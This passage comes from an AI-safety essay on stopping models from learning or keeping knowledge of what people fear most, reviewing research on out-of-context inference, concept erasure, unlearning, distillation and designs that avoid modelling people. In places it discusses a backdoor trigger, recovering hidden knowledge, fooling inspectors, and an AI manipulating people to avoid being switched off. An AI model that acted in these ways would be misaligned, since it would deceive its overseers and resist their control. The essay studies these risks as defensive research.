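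*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) helps reconcile these failures with the hidden city. It also found that models couldn't combine two newly learned facts without writing out their reasoning. However, they succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document, which conflicts with what Hu and colleagues found. They also succeeded when one fact was new and the other came from pretraining.

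Identifying Paris is a case of this second kind. Only the code name and its distances are new, because the model learned the geography of Europe in pretraining, whereas XenoGlimmer's birth year depends on two invented facts unconnected to anything else the model has learned.

The things people dread are more like Paris than like the invented people, because the clues a filter leaves behind concern pain, death and hospitals, which pretraining covers well. The results with invented people would be more reassuring if the withheld fact were arbitrary, such as which patient on a ward had refused a ventilator.

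### A nudge towards something familiar

One explanation of how this inference works also relies mainly on the model's existing concepts. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated several of the experiments on Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it by adding a small set of new weights, which let them measure exactly what those weights contributed as the model processed each word.

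Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning's contribution to the model's internal state almost always pointed in nearly the same direction, even for an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The fine-tuning had mostly learned a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's internal state towards some concept. They then trained steering vectors directly, with no other change to the model, and on most tasks these led to the same inferences as fine-tuning or better ones.

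In one task, the model learned to choose the safe option in a range of invented situations, without labels showing which option was safe. Afterwards it described itself as cautious. The words closest to the learned direction included "cautious" and terms for "reduce" in several languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a general concept of caution, which it used for many purposes. Training pushed it towards that concept because the concept helped with the examples, and this also changed its answers to other questions.

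They claim this for many cases, not all. When they trained the model to take risks only after a certain trigger, it learned the behaviour but couldn't report that it had a trigger, whichever way they trained it. When they fine-tuned every layer instead of one, the model hardly inferred the hidden cities or functions. But repeated training runs on the same function produced noticeably different vectors, which could make it harder for a designer to find and block the direction that carries a forbidden distinction.

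A push towards a general concept might also explain why training on harmless material can have surprisingly broad effects. Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it started to act in general as though it were in the 19th century, according to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). A reviewer checking that training data line by line would have found only bird names. Similarly, training on unremarkable nursing notes could push a model towards the outlook of someone who has watched many people die, including views on which deaths are worst.

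How far such an effect spreads depends on the trait and the training method. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports on models that learned to behave in an unsafe or flattering way on one subject and were then asked about others. Unsafe behaviour spread less when training changed only the later layers of the network. Flattery spread almost fully whichever layers the researchers trained, so a precaution that contains one trait may not contain another.

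### What stronger models do with the same clues

The early experiments on this kind of inference used models that are very weak by today's standards. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned GPT-3, which dates from 2020, on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the model a question in English and prompted it to answer as Pangolin. It had to reply in German without having seen an example. When the training data repeated a single description of each chatbot, the largest GPT-3 model hardly improved on its untrained score of 2 per cent. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it scored 17 per cent across the seven chatbots.

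Ordinary text easily meets that condition, since people describe pain and fear in many ways. Accuracy also rose with model size for both GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA. Combining two documents was harder, and the best model scored 9 per cent when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot.

Berglund and colleagues also showed that a fact learned this way can affect how a model behaves under a later objective. They used reinforcement learning to train a small LLaMA model to write film reviews, with a reward of up to 1 for a positive tone and an extra 10 for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. A model already trained on the descriptions of Pangolin soon wrote in German 88 per cent of the time, while one trained on the same data without those descriptions never obtained the larger reward.

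Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested the reverse inference, from behaviour to name. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots, showed each model a conversation in the style of one of them, and asked the model its name. After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o said it was Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot, at least 84 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent when it had seen no replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, one that prefers words beginning with vowels and one that answers every question with an incorrect yes or no. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

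That success is narrow, but a second experiment supports it. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words that begin with vowels. A model that had already learned the description of the vowel chatbot began 50 per cent of its words with vowels after four rounds, while a model that had not been taught the description took all seven. For GPT-4o mini, the description made no significant difference.

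GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On coins, mixtures and parity, it was no better at predicting examples like those in training, but it was better at stating the hidden fact behind them. The researchers warn that the two models may differ in more than size. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) found a related pattern when the clues were in the prompt. Models inferred a task's hidden structure less often than people did, and open models inferred it more often the more parameters they had.

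Most of these models are far behind current ones. On a capability index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many test results, GPT-4o scores 128.8 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167. Nobody seems to have repeated the hidden-city or birth-year experiments on a 2026 model, but newer tests measure whether models can combine facts they already know without writing out their reasoning.

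In 2023, a sceptic proposed testing this ability by asking a model to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025, each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. Redwood could not directly switch off Gemini's hidden reasoning and says there is a small chance that this inflated Gemini's results.

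Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at this rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. GPT-5.5's successors seem to have gone further. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* presents selected questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. Astra did well on some, passably on others and badly on the rest.

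These tests use facts from pretraining, so they don't show that the newer models could work out XenoGlimmer's birth year. They are more relevant to what a model could work out about pain and death. In ordinary use, a model can also write out its reasoning, so it can list facts it has learned about hospice care, refusals of treatment and chronic pain, and draw the conclusion from them.

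## Removing a distinction after it has been learned

Filtering leaves clues that a capable model may combine. Designers could instead let a model learn from everything and then remove the forbidden distinction, either from the model's representations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) or from the weights that determine how it computes them.

### What a probe can read

To find out whether a representation contains a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier whose only input is the representation. For example, they might run 10,000 short stories through a language model, save the few thousand numbers that a middle layer computes for each story, and label each one according to whether somebody dies or suffers something worse. They then train the probe on most of the stories and test whether it can predict the labels of the rest. If it predicts them better than chance,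 the representation contains the distinction in a form that this kind of probe can use. If it doesn't, another kind of probe might still succeed.

Concept erasure alters the representation so that probes fail. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which works against linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Let x be a story's representation, and let z be 1 if the story contains a fate worse than death and 0 if it contains only a death. The method relies on a theorem that the following statements are either all true or all false.

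- Every number in x has zero covariance with z, meaning that it doesn't tend to be higher or lower when z is 1.
- The average of x is the same for both kinds of story.
- No linear probe predicts z with a lower average error than a constant guess that ignores x.

The proof starts from the fact that a linear probe's average score for a group of stories equals its score for the group's average representation. If two groups have the same average representation, every linear probe therefore gives them the same average score. The theorem measures error with convex functions, which include the usual ones for training classifiers. With a convex function, varying the scores within a group around their average never reduces the average error, so a probe can do no better than giving every story the same score. If the average representations differ, a probe can reduce its error by giving a small weight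 to the direction of the difference.

To erase the distinction, LEACE therefore only has to make the averages equal:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the representations. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part along the line between the two groups' averages, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes one direction out of thousands. Of all the linear edits that do this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the representation.

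To fit the formula, designers have to calculate the direction that separates death from outcomes worse than death, and the fitted formula then contains that direction. If a sign error turned the formula's minus into a plus, the model would represent the difference twice as strongly as before.

### Stories with the same average temperature

A nonlinear probe may still succeed after LEACE is applied. Suppose one of the numbers in x is the temperature in the story. The quiet deaths all happen at 20 degrees. Three quarters of the torture stories happen in a cell at 40 degrees, and the rest in a cold store at −40. The torture stories therefore also average 20 degrees, so the covariance between temperature and story type is zero and LEACE leaves the number unchanged. But a probe that can square numbers can measure how far each temperature is from 20 and sort every story correctly.

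Even a linear score helps tell the stories apart here, since a randomly chosen torture story is hotter than a randomly chosen quiet death 75 per cent of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still be useful for ranking pairs when the averages are equal, because the theorem concerns a different measure of error. A designer who wants to stop a system from ranking bad outcomes should therefore test how well it ranks them.

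*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes erasing a property across all the data from erasing it within each category of the task. Suppose another number in x is 2 points higher for torture than for death in war stories, and 2 points lower in hospital stories. If there are equal numbers of each kind of story, the overall averages for torture and death match. But a linear probe for war stories alone can use the difference to tell them apart, and a system that works in a hospital may need only the difference in hospital stories.

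How much erasing a property harms a model's other abilities depends on how much they rely on that property. *LEACE* reports a test on short biographies, in which the method removed gender from the representations of the language model BERT. Linear probes could then predict the person's gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The classifier's gender bias, measured as the typical gap between how often it correctly identified men's and women's professions, fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations brought the gap back up to 15.8 points, although linear probes still couldn't detect gender.

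Another test erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA needed 0.62 bits to encode each byte of text (roughly one English letter) before erasure and 1.96 after. Erasing random directions instead made no difference. Pythia 12B, another of the models, did worse after erasure than a predictor that uses only how common each word is. Few properties matter as much to language as parts of speech, so erasing the concept of fates worse than death would presumably do less damage. *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts.

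### Classifiers trained after the erasure

Designers can also penalize a network for representing a property while it is still learning its task. In adversarial removal, a second classifier, the adversary, is trained to predict the property from the network's representation. The network receives the adversary's training signal with the sign reversed, so it learns to make the adversary fail. If the adversary does no better than guessing, the property seems to have been removed.

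Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. They trained networks on tasks such as predicting whether a tweet had originally contained a happy or an unhappy emoji. An adversary tried to predict the author's race, which an earlier study had estimated from the author's location and words. Half the tweets came from each of the two racial groups, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

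Without adversarial training, a classifier could predict race from the network's representation 64.5 per cent of the time. After adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data. It was right 56.0 per cent of the time, and 59.7 per cent on tweets that hadn't been part of the adversarial training. The method had removed some of the information, but judging by the adversary's accuracy would overestimate how much.

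Using five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8 per cent. With ten, the network couldn't learn its main task at all. Rare words seem to have been part of the problem, probably because they didn't appear often enough for the network to learn to disguise them. Words for unusual forms of torture are also rare, so the worst outcomes may be especially hard to hide this way.

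Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, say that a network overlearns when it comes to represent properties that aren't part of its task. For example, they trained a network to tell men's faces from women's, then trained a classifier to predict race from the network's last layer. The classifier was right 62.2 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 per cent for guessing.

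They repeated this with networks trained on faces of only one race. The classifier's accuracy was still between 60.8 and 62.0 per cent, although these networks couldn't have learned about racial differences from their own data. They had learned features of faces in general, and those features also separated races that weren't in their training data. Similarly, a network trained without examples of torture might still represent it differently from a quiet death, because it has learned about voices, injuries and time from other material.

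The table shows the percentage of cases in which a classifier could identify a hidden property from the last layer, before and after two kinds of censoring. One kind used an adversary. The other limited how much information the representation could carry about the input, and about the hidden property in particular.

| Network's task | Hidden property | Guessing | No censoring | Adversary | Limited information |
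|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Man or woman | Which of 500 people | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Indoors or outdoors | Which type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |

Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring can't suppress what networks overlearn. This conclusion seems too strong for the last row, where limiting the information left the classifier barely better than guessing and lowered accuracy on the main task by only 1.6 points. Another technique, meant to undo the censoring, raised the classifier's accuracy only to 3.1 per cent. This row is also the most similar to using a single "bad" label for death and everything worse, since the network had to tell indoors from outdoors without distinguishing a kitchen from a bedroom.

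Censoring worked much less well on other tasks. It reduced the accuracy of a network that recognised people in photographs from 77.3 to 29.6 per cent, and a classifier could still tell fairly well whether two faces came from the same photograph. A general assistant can discard less than a network with one simple task, because it needs most of what it has learned for one request or another.

All known kinds of censoring also need labelled examples of the property in the training data. Designers therefore can't remove every description of torture from the data and also train an adversary to detect torture.

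### How much perfect erasure would leave

Methods for hiding a property from one kind of nonlinear classifier don't work well against other kinds, which is the weakness Xu and colleagues found. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can feasibly block every classifier without destroying useful information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the property might be encrypted in the data, and an eraser couldn't find it without breaking the encryption.

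*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines how much information a representation can keep once no reader of any kind can recover the property. It gives a method that guarantees perfect erasure, but the method assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and that the designers know how likely each one is, which may be hard to establish without a lot of data.

A method that removes a distinction perfectly can still leave a useless representation. Suppose a medical system represents four equally common levels of pain, numbered from 1 to 4, and its designers want to hide whether the pain is in the upper or the lower half. They could merge level 1 with level 3, and level 2 with level 4. The representation would then keep 1 of its original 2 bits, and nobody could use it to tell which half a patient was in. But the system would treat a stubbed toe at level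 1 the same as a broken leg at level 3.

### Hidden, deleted or still implied

These methods all change what a network computes or what a classifier can read from its representations. LEACE adds an operation but leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who removes that operation gets the distinction back. Unlearning is meant to change the weights themselves so that the model behaves as though it had never learned certain material.

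Unlearning can mean several things. Suppose a model has learned that patients with a certain condition usually refuse a ventilator. Developers could stop the model from stating this fact but leave it in the weights. They could delete the fact from the weights, so that nobody could recover it. Or they could delete both the fact and enough of what the model knows about the condition, ventilators and patients to stop it from working the fact out again.

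*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often confuse suppressing a model's outputs with removing information from it. A model doesn't store each fact in a separate entry that can be deleted, as a database does. The standard for removal is to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted documents, which is very expensive. Even retraining removes only those documents, and the model can still learn similar patterns from the many others. The paper's example is a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman, which might still produce something that looks like him.

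Evidence of what people dread is spread over so many documents that removing it from a model is much more like removing the concept of Spiderman than removing one picture of him.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to test whether a fact has gone or is only hidden. Their standard for removal is strict. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but if history had been different and the answer were 1949, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from chance. Formally, if Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, then

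I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is Shannon's mutual information. Nobody can measure this directly, so Deeb and Roger used a large set of independent facts that a model was supposed to have unlearned. They taught it four-fifths of them again and tested it on the rest. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when an unrelated event happened, so if the model could suddenly date the untaught events, the dates must still have been in its weights. The measure is

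recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Researchers applied three unlearning methods to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested the model on the years of historical events, general academic questions and questions on hazardous subjects. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than deleted them. In one experiment, unlearning so strong that it ruined the model's other knowledge still didn't delete the dates.

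But when the researchers used fine-tuning to teach the model invented birthdays, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent. Lucky guesses account for much of that, because the questions were multiple-choice with four options. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse, though they tested only one such set of facts. Models learn in pretraining what people dread, so the higher figure is probably the better guide.

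Their test would be hard to apply to a ranking of bad outcomes, because it works only if the facts used for retraining don't help the model infer the facts being tested. Comparisons between bad outcomes aren't independent in this way. Someone who learns that people would rather drown than burn, and rather freeze than drown, can work out that they would rather freeze than burn. If an unlearned model got the last comparison right after retraining on the other two, nobody could tell whether it had remembered the answer or worked it out. The strict definition also covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess, which is the same limit as in Dwork and Naor's theorem.

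### Deleting the reasons as well

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied unlearning facts that can be deduced from others. Suppose a model knows that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross, and that Camila's child is Wyatt. Deleting the last fact achieves little, because it follows from the other two under their rules about families. They call unlearning deep if nobody can deduce the deleted fact from those that remain. The logical reasoner who must give up premises along with a belief faces a similar problem, but here developers have to make the change in a network's weights.

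There are often several ways to stop a model from deducing a fact. To keep it from deducing who Camila's child is, one could delete either the fact about her husband or the one about Wyatt's father. Wu and colleagues define a minimal set as a set of facts whose deletion makes the target impossible to deduce, with nothing deleted unnecessarily. They score a method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method deleted, using the set that gives the best result. Accuracy is the share of the facts outside that set that the model still knows.

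In one study, researchers invented 100 people and taught four language models 400 family relationships and 300 other facts about them, such as jobs and birthplaces. They then tested four unlearning methods on 55 target facts, one at a time. No method reached 0.8 on both recall (the share of the facts needing removal that were removed) and the share of other facts kept. When recall was at least 0.8, the best combination of model and method kept 77 per cent of the other facts. Deleting only the target was much easier, and the best method did so with little loss of other facts.

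The damage was greatest to knowledge closely related to the target. With the two larger models, the best method kept over 80 per cent of the facts about jobs and birthplaces but only about 60 per cent of the family relationships. Deleting the reasons people consider an outcome terrible might similarly damage a model's knowledge of pain and illness more than its knowledge of geography.

Three of the four methods worked better on the larger models, possibly because larger models better represent the connections between facts. But the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues taught the facts by fine-tuning, which made some facts easier to remove in Deeb and Roger's experiment.

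*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tries to choose the supporting facts more carefully. It maps the facts and looser associations from which a model could reconstruct the target, then looks for a minimal set to delete that would break every route it has verified. This should reduce the damage, but the model could still reconstruct the target through a route that the mapping misses.

Distinctions would be surprisingly easy to remove from a bare ranking. Suppose people rank 20 outcomes from best to worst, with death in 15th place and five outcomes below it. This gives 190 pairwise comparisons. If designers delete only the five that rank death above the worse outcomes, nobody can deduce them from the other 185. But the model still knows the order of the worst five, so a reversed objective could still pick the worst. To merge death and everything below it into one category, designers have to delete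 all 15 comparisons among those six outcomes, and nobody can deduce these from the remaining 175 either.

Such comparisons are hard to remove because a language model probably doesn't store them as a list. It has learned that a burn hurts, that a worse burn hurts more and that ten years last longer than a day. It can infer many of the 15 comparisons from these facts, which it also needs to advise somebody about a burn. In this case, even the set of supporting facts whose removal does the least damage might include a good deal of ordinary medicine.

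### A new model trained on an old one's outputs

Hidden knowledge returns so easily partly because the unlearned model still has most of its old weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the knowledge can return easily even when the unlearned model behaves perfectly. They trained a small, 100-million-parameter language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an otherwise identical model on English alone. They call the English-only model the oracle, because it behaves exactly as a model that has unlearned Korean should.

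They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both Korean and English text, until the two gave almost the same predictions. The bilingual model now behaved as if it had forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A new network that started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The bilingual model's original weights had evidently preserved something that did not show in its outputs.

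Developers already make cheaper models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Lee and colleagues therefore propose unlearning first and distilling afterwards. The first step needs no oracle, since ordinary unlearning methods can suppress the unwanted ability in the original model. The second step trains a new network to copy the suppressed model. With three unlearning methods, the new network was much more resistant to relearning than the suppressed model, and in some cases it nearly matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

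The results of distillation still depend on how well the first step, unlearning, works. In an arithmetic test, the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. One unlearning method left accuracy at 80 per cent on addition and subtraction and 1.3 per cent on multiplication and division. Another left it at 62 and 6.8 per cent respectively, and distillation worked less well after it.

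Training a new network from scratch costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model only partly before repairing it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the weights don't change. As α approaches 1, less of the old model remains. β controls the size of the noise. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires labels for all of it.

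These are good results, but Korean is relatively easy to remove because a model can write English without revealing any Korean grammar, while it can hardly help people without revealing what they want to avoid. If the suppressed model still recommends painkillers, comforts the bereaved and tells people to leave a burning house, the new network learns from all of that. Like a model trained on filtered text, it may then work out what was left out. Distillation would remove a ranking of bad outcomes only if the suppressed model's outputs no longer reflected that ranking, even indirectly.

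Measuring success would also require an oracle, a model that never learned what is being removed, as a standard for how slowly a model should relearn it. Lee and colleagues could train one by leaving out all the Korean text, but there seems to be no such model for what people dread.

### Putting the knowledge where designers can delete it

Designers can make removal easier by deciding during training where a model stores what it learns. Normally, each piece of text can change any weight in the network. Training calculates a gradient, the adjustment to each weight that would reduce the error on that text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the text, and a 0 in the mask blocks the adjustment. Designers could let text about a chosen subject adjust only one part of the network, then delete that part after training.

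*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports on a later version called selective gradient masking. The researchers tested it by removing one language from models trained on two, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. In both cases it removed the chosen knowledge with less harm to the rest than filtering did. The knowledge was also hard to restore by fine-tuning, unlike knowledge removed by ordinary unlearning. However, the method uses computation less efficiently.

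This method is useful here mainly because it tolerates labelling mistakes, as does the related method of Roland and colleagues. Labellers would miss many of the passing remarks that show what people dread. In the two-language test, very little of what the model learned from unlabelled text in the unwanted language ended up outside the removable part.

But a model usually learns several things from a passing remark. A newspaper report of a fatal crash teaches it about roads, cars and English grammar as well as preferences. If all of that goes into the removable part, the rest of the model learns less about driving. Routing single words would have the same problem as filtering them. Designers would also have to separate knowing that something hurts from knowing that people would rather die than endure it, and that boundary is less clear than the fairly clear one around a language or a school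 subject.

If they managed this, they would also have gathered much of the model's information about the worst outcomes into one labelled part of the network. They would need to delete that part before building a reward model from a copy of the network, or the objective would have direct access to that information.

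## Designing an AI that does not look, or does not want to know

A system that has lost a piece of knowledge can recover it by investigating the world again, so designers might try to control what it investigates as well as what it reads and remembers. An AI with what Yudkowsky calls an epistemic exclusion would not model some part of reality, or would model it only with methods too crude to give the best possible predictions. If the AI can redesign itself, it must also not want to model that part, or it could remove the limit. When Yudkowsky described the idea in 2015, he wrote that nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that would survive the AI redesigning itself.

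### A substitute for the forbidden model

A system that has to get everything else right is likely to rebuild the excluded fact in some other form, as his examples of the basement and the number 333 suggest.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will refuse a ventilator and which will choose a hospice, but the system's designers have excluded any model of whether patients would rather die than live with their illness. Of the half who would rather die, 90 per cent refuse the ventilator and 90 per cent choose the hospice. Of the other half, 10 per cent make each choice. If the system predicts the two choices separately, the best probability it can assign to each is 50 per cent, giving a total error of 2 bits per patient. But 82 per cent of patients who refuse the ventilator also choose the hospice, and a system that uses this connection reduces its error to about 1.68 bits.

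When a system has dozens of choices to predict, the simplest method is probably to give each patient a single number that rises with every refusal and helps to predict the next one. That number works as a measure of whether the patient would rather die, even though nobody has labelled it that way. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the system predict a 50 per cent chance that somebody who has just refused a ventilator will choose the hospice. Excluding a fact therefore makes the system somewhat less accurate wherever that fact affects something it has to predict.

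### Crude models of minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a task-directed AGI (a "genie") that may model minds only in ways its designers have approved as simple enough. The restriction has a much broader purpose than hiding what people dread. A very detailed simulation of a person might itself be conscious and suffer, a problem Arbital calls mindcrime. An AI that understood its programmers well could manipulate them, and one that thought hard about distant superintelligences might give them a way to influence it. Knowing little about minds would also make it somewhat harder for the AI to improve itself.

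The restriction on a behaviourist AI limits how detailed its models of minds can be more than what they can be about. The AI could contain an extremely crude model, such as "people would rather die than be tortured without end", without simulating anybody. Designers would need a further exclusion to hide that fact from it.

Arbital considers two ways to build such an AI. One system would detect when a problem is about to require a model of a mind and hand the problem to the approved models. It would need to reliably notice every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model things that people partly affect, such as wheat prices or traffic. The other system would be unable to improve itself. Its designers would choose each of its abilities individually, and human monitors would approve each new subject. The monitors would have to be extremely vigilant, especially if the system asked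 for a new way of modelling people every second.

It should be much easier to design an AI that ignores distant civilisations than one that ignores people's wishes. Nobody has seen any aliens, so ignoring them would make the AI's other predictions almost no worse, whereas people's wishes affect almost everything it is likely to work on.

A commenter under the page thought the idea too improbable to be worth attention until more urgent work ran out, since people would have to accept an enormous loss of usefulness for safety. The commenter also found it hard to imagine an AI that its designers could more or less control until it started thinking about people, and thought such a fault would point to a deeper problem that would cause trouble in another way. This is a strong objection to relying on the restriction alone, but it doesn't show that the restriction would be useless as a second line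 of defence.

### Why errors might matter less

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) ask researchers to put more effort into safe AI designs that don't need a human model, their term for anything in an AI that models people's preferences, judgement or behaviour.

Much of their argument is about mistakes. Designers may build a system slightly different from the one they intended, so every system close to the intended design ought to be safe. A bug changes how a system's behaviour depends on its knowledge. If that knowledge has little mutual information with human preferences, the faulty behaviour can't depend much on those preferences either. They describe three ways a bug could lead to harm.

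- Wrongly encoded values. Designers intend a limited task, but the system ends up maximising something without limit, perhaps with the wrong sign. Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that "something" were abstract, like solving puzzles, than closely connected to what people want.
- Manipulation. A system with a good model of people can work out which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Little separates a design that models people accurately from one that uses the model to deceive them.
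- Threats. If the system cares about people's values and isn't secure, others can gain by threatening those values.

The first route (Yudkowsky's sign error) and the third (extortion) depend on what the objective refers to, but the second (manipulation) does not. A system with a harmless-looking objective, such as solving as many puzzles as possible, could use knowledge of people's fears to stop them from switching it off. Manipulation, unlike the other two routes, therefore gives designers a direct reason to restrict the world model.

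But mutual information is only a rough guide to the danger, because a million bits about people's taste in films might do less harm than the one bit specifying which end of their scale is bad.

Kumar and Garrabrant also want people to be able to check an AI's work independently. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system, half its designs are good, and all the good ones pass inspection. If the AI knows nothing about the inspectors, perhaps 10 per cent of its bad designs pass too, so a design that passes has a 91 per cent chance of being good. If the AI has learned what inspectors like, perhaps 80 per cent of its bad designs pass, and the chance falls to 56 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show why passing is weaker evidence of a good design when the AI has learned what inspectors like. Avoiding human models doesn't remove the problem entirely, because designers who keep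 rejecting and repairing a system until it passes are also selecting for systems that fool them, though Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker.

They list many difficulties themselves. It is hard to specify a useful task without referring to people, and the best way to match some human abilities may be to copy them, even if this also copies human preferences. Abstract tasks also reveal information about people, much as Alice's room revealed what she cared about. A transit system is for people, so its specification has to include some information about them, and even a set of puzzles contains information about whoever composed it. For example, an AI that only designs circuits might receive a scoring rule in which one pacemaker failure outweighs a million hours of battery life. It could infer that somebody badly wants to avoid that failure.

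They conclude that designers should decide early whether to include a human model, because one is worth having only if it is very good. This counts against removing only the part about what people dread, which would leave an incomplete model.

### Watching for thoughts about people

By 2021 Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human modelling had changed. In a conversation with Rohin Shah, whose transcript Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, he argued that people might learn to distinguish an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that models humans to help them from one that models them to manipulate them. A ban on all human modelling would therefore rest on a distinction that overseers could detect.

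Shah replied that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task. An AI for physics needs to know little about people, whoever trains it, and an AI for marketing needs to know a lot. Garrabrant pointed out that the training matters too. If overseers judge only the AI's answers to physics problems, they needn't reveal much about themselves. If they also judge how it reasons, a common proposal for making AI safer, they reveal a good deal about how people think and what they object to. Shah agreed and guessed, using numbers he said he had made up, that judging the reasoning might give a physics AI ten times as much information about people and a marketing AI about 1 per cent more.

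Oversight is supposed to make an AI safe, but it also exposes the AI to the information that designers want to withhold. Without oversight, the AI would have to discover how to reason by something like evolution, and people might not understand the result.

Garrabrant and Shah both doubted that an AI without human models would work out. Garrabrant wanted people to investigate it because he was also pessimistic about the alternatives, while Shah thought training with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. Shah also thought the physics AI would be safer only up to a point. If a far more capable version had goals, it would probably want resources. People control those, so it would have a reason to study them and could do so quickly.

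### Why a system would want to look

Shah's last point, about motivation, relates to a theorem that the British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, which says that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024), an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson had anticipated the result.

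Suppose a medical AI has to decide whether to give a patient a strong painkiller that causes drowsiness. Giving it is worth 10 if the patient would rather be drowsy than in pain, and −10 if the patient would rather stay alert. Withholding it is worth 0 either way. The AI puts the chance that the patient wants the drug at 70 per cent, so giving it has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and the AI gives it.

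Now suppose the AI can first read a form stating the patient's preference. If the form is always right, the AI gives the drug only to patients who want it, and the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, or 7. The table shows what happens if the form is sometimes wrong.

| How often the form is right | What the AI does after reading it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The AI doesn't read it | Gives the drug | 4 |
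| 60% | Gives the drug whatever the form says | 4 |
| 90% | Does what the form says | 6 |
| Always | Does what the form says | 7 |

The form never makes things worse, because the AI can always ignore it. In general, if e is what the evidence might show, a is an action and U its value,

average over e of [the highest expected U of any a, given e] ≥ the highest expected U of any a without the evidence

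The two sides are equal if some action is best whatever the evidence shows, as with the 60 per cent form. Otherwise looking has a positive expected value. The theorem is about expectations, so a particular form may still mislead the AI.

An AI that tries to do what people want will usually do better if it knows what they want to avoid. The better it pursues its objective, the more reason it has to find out, which is a problem for designers who want to keep it ignorant.

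### When it pays not to know

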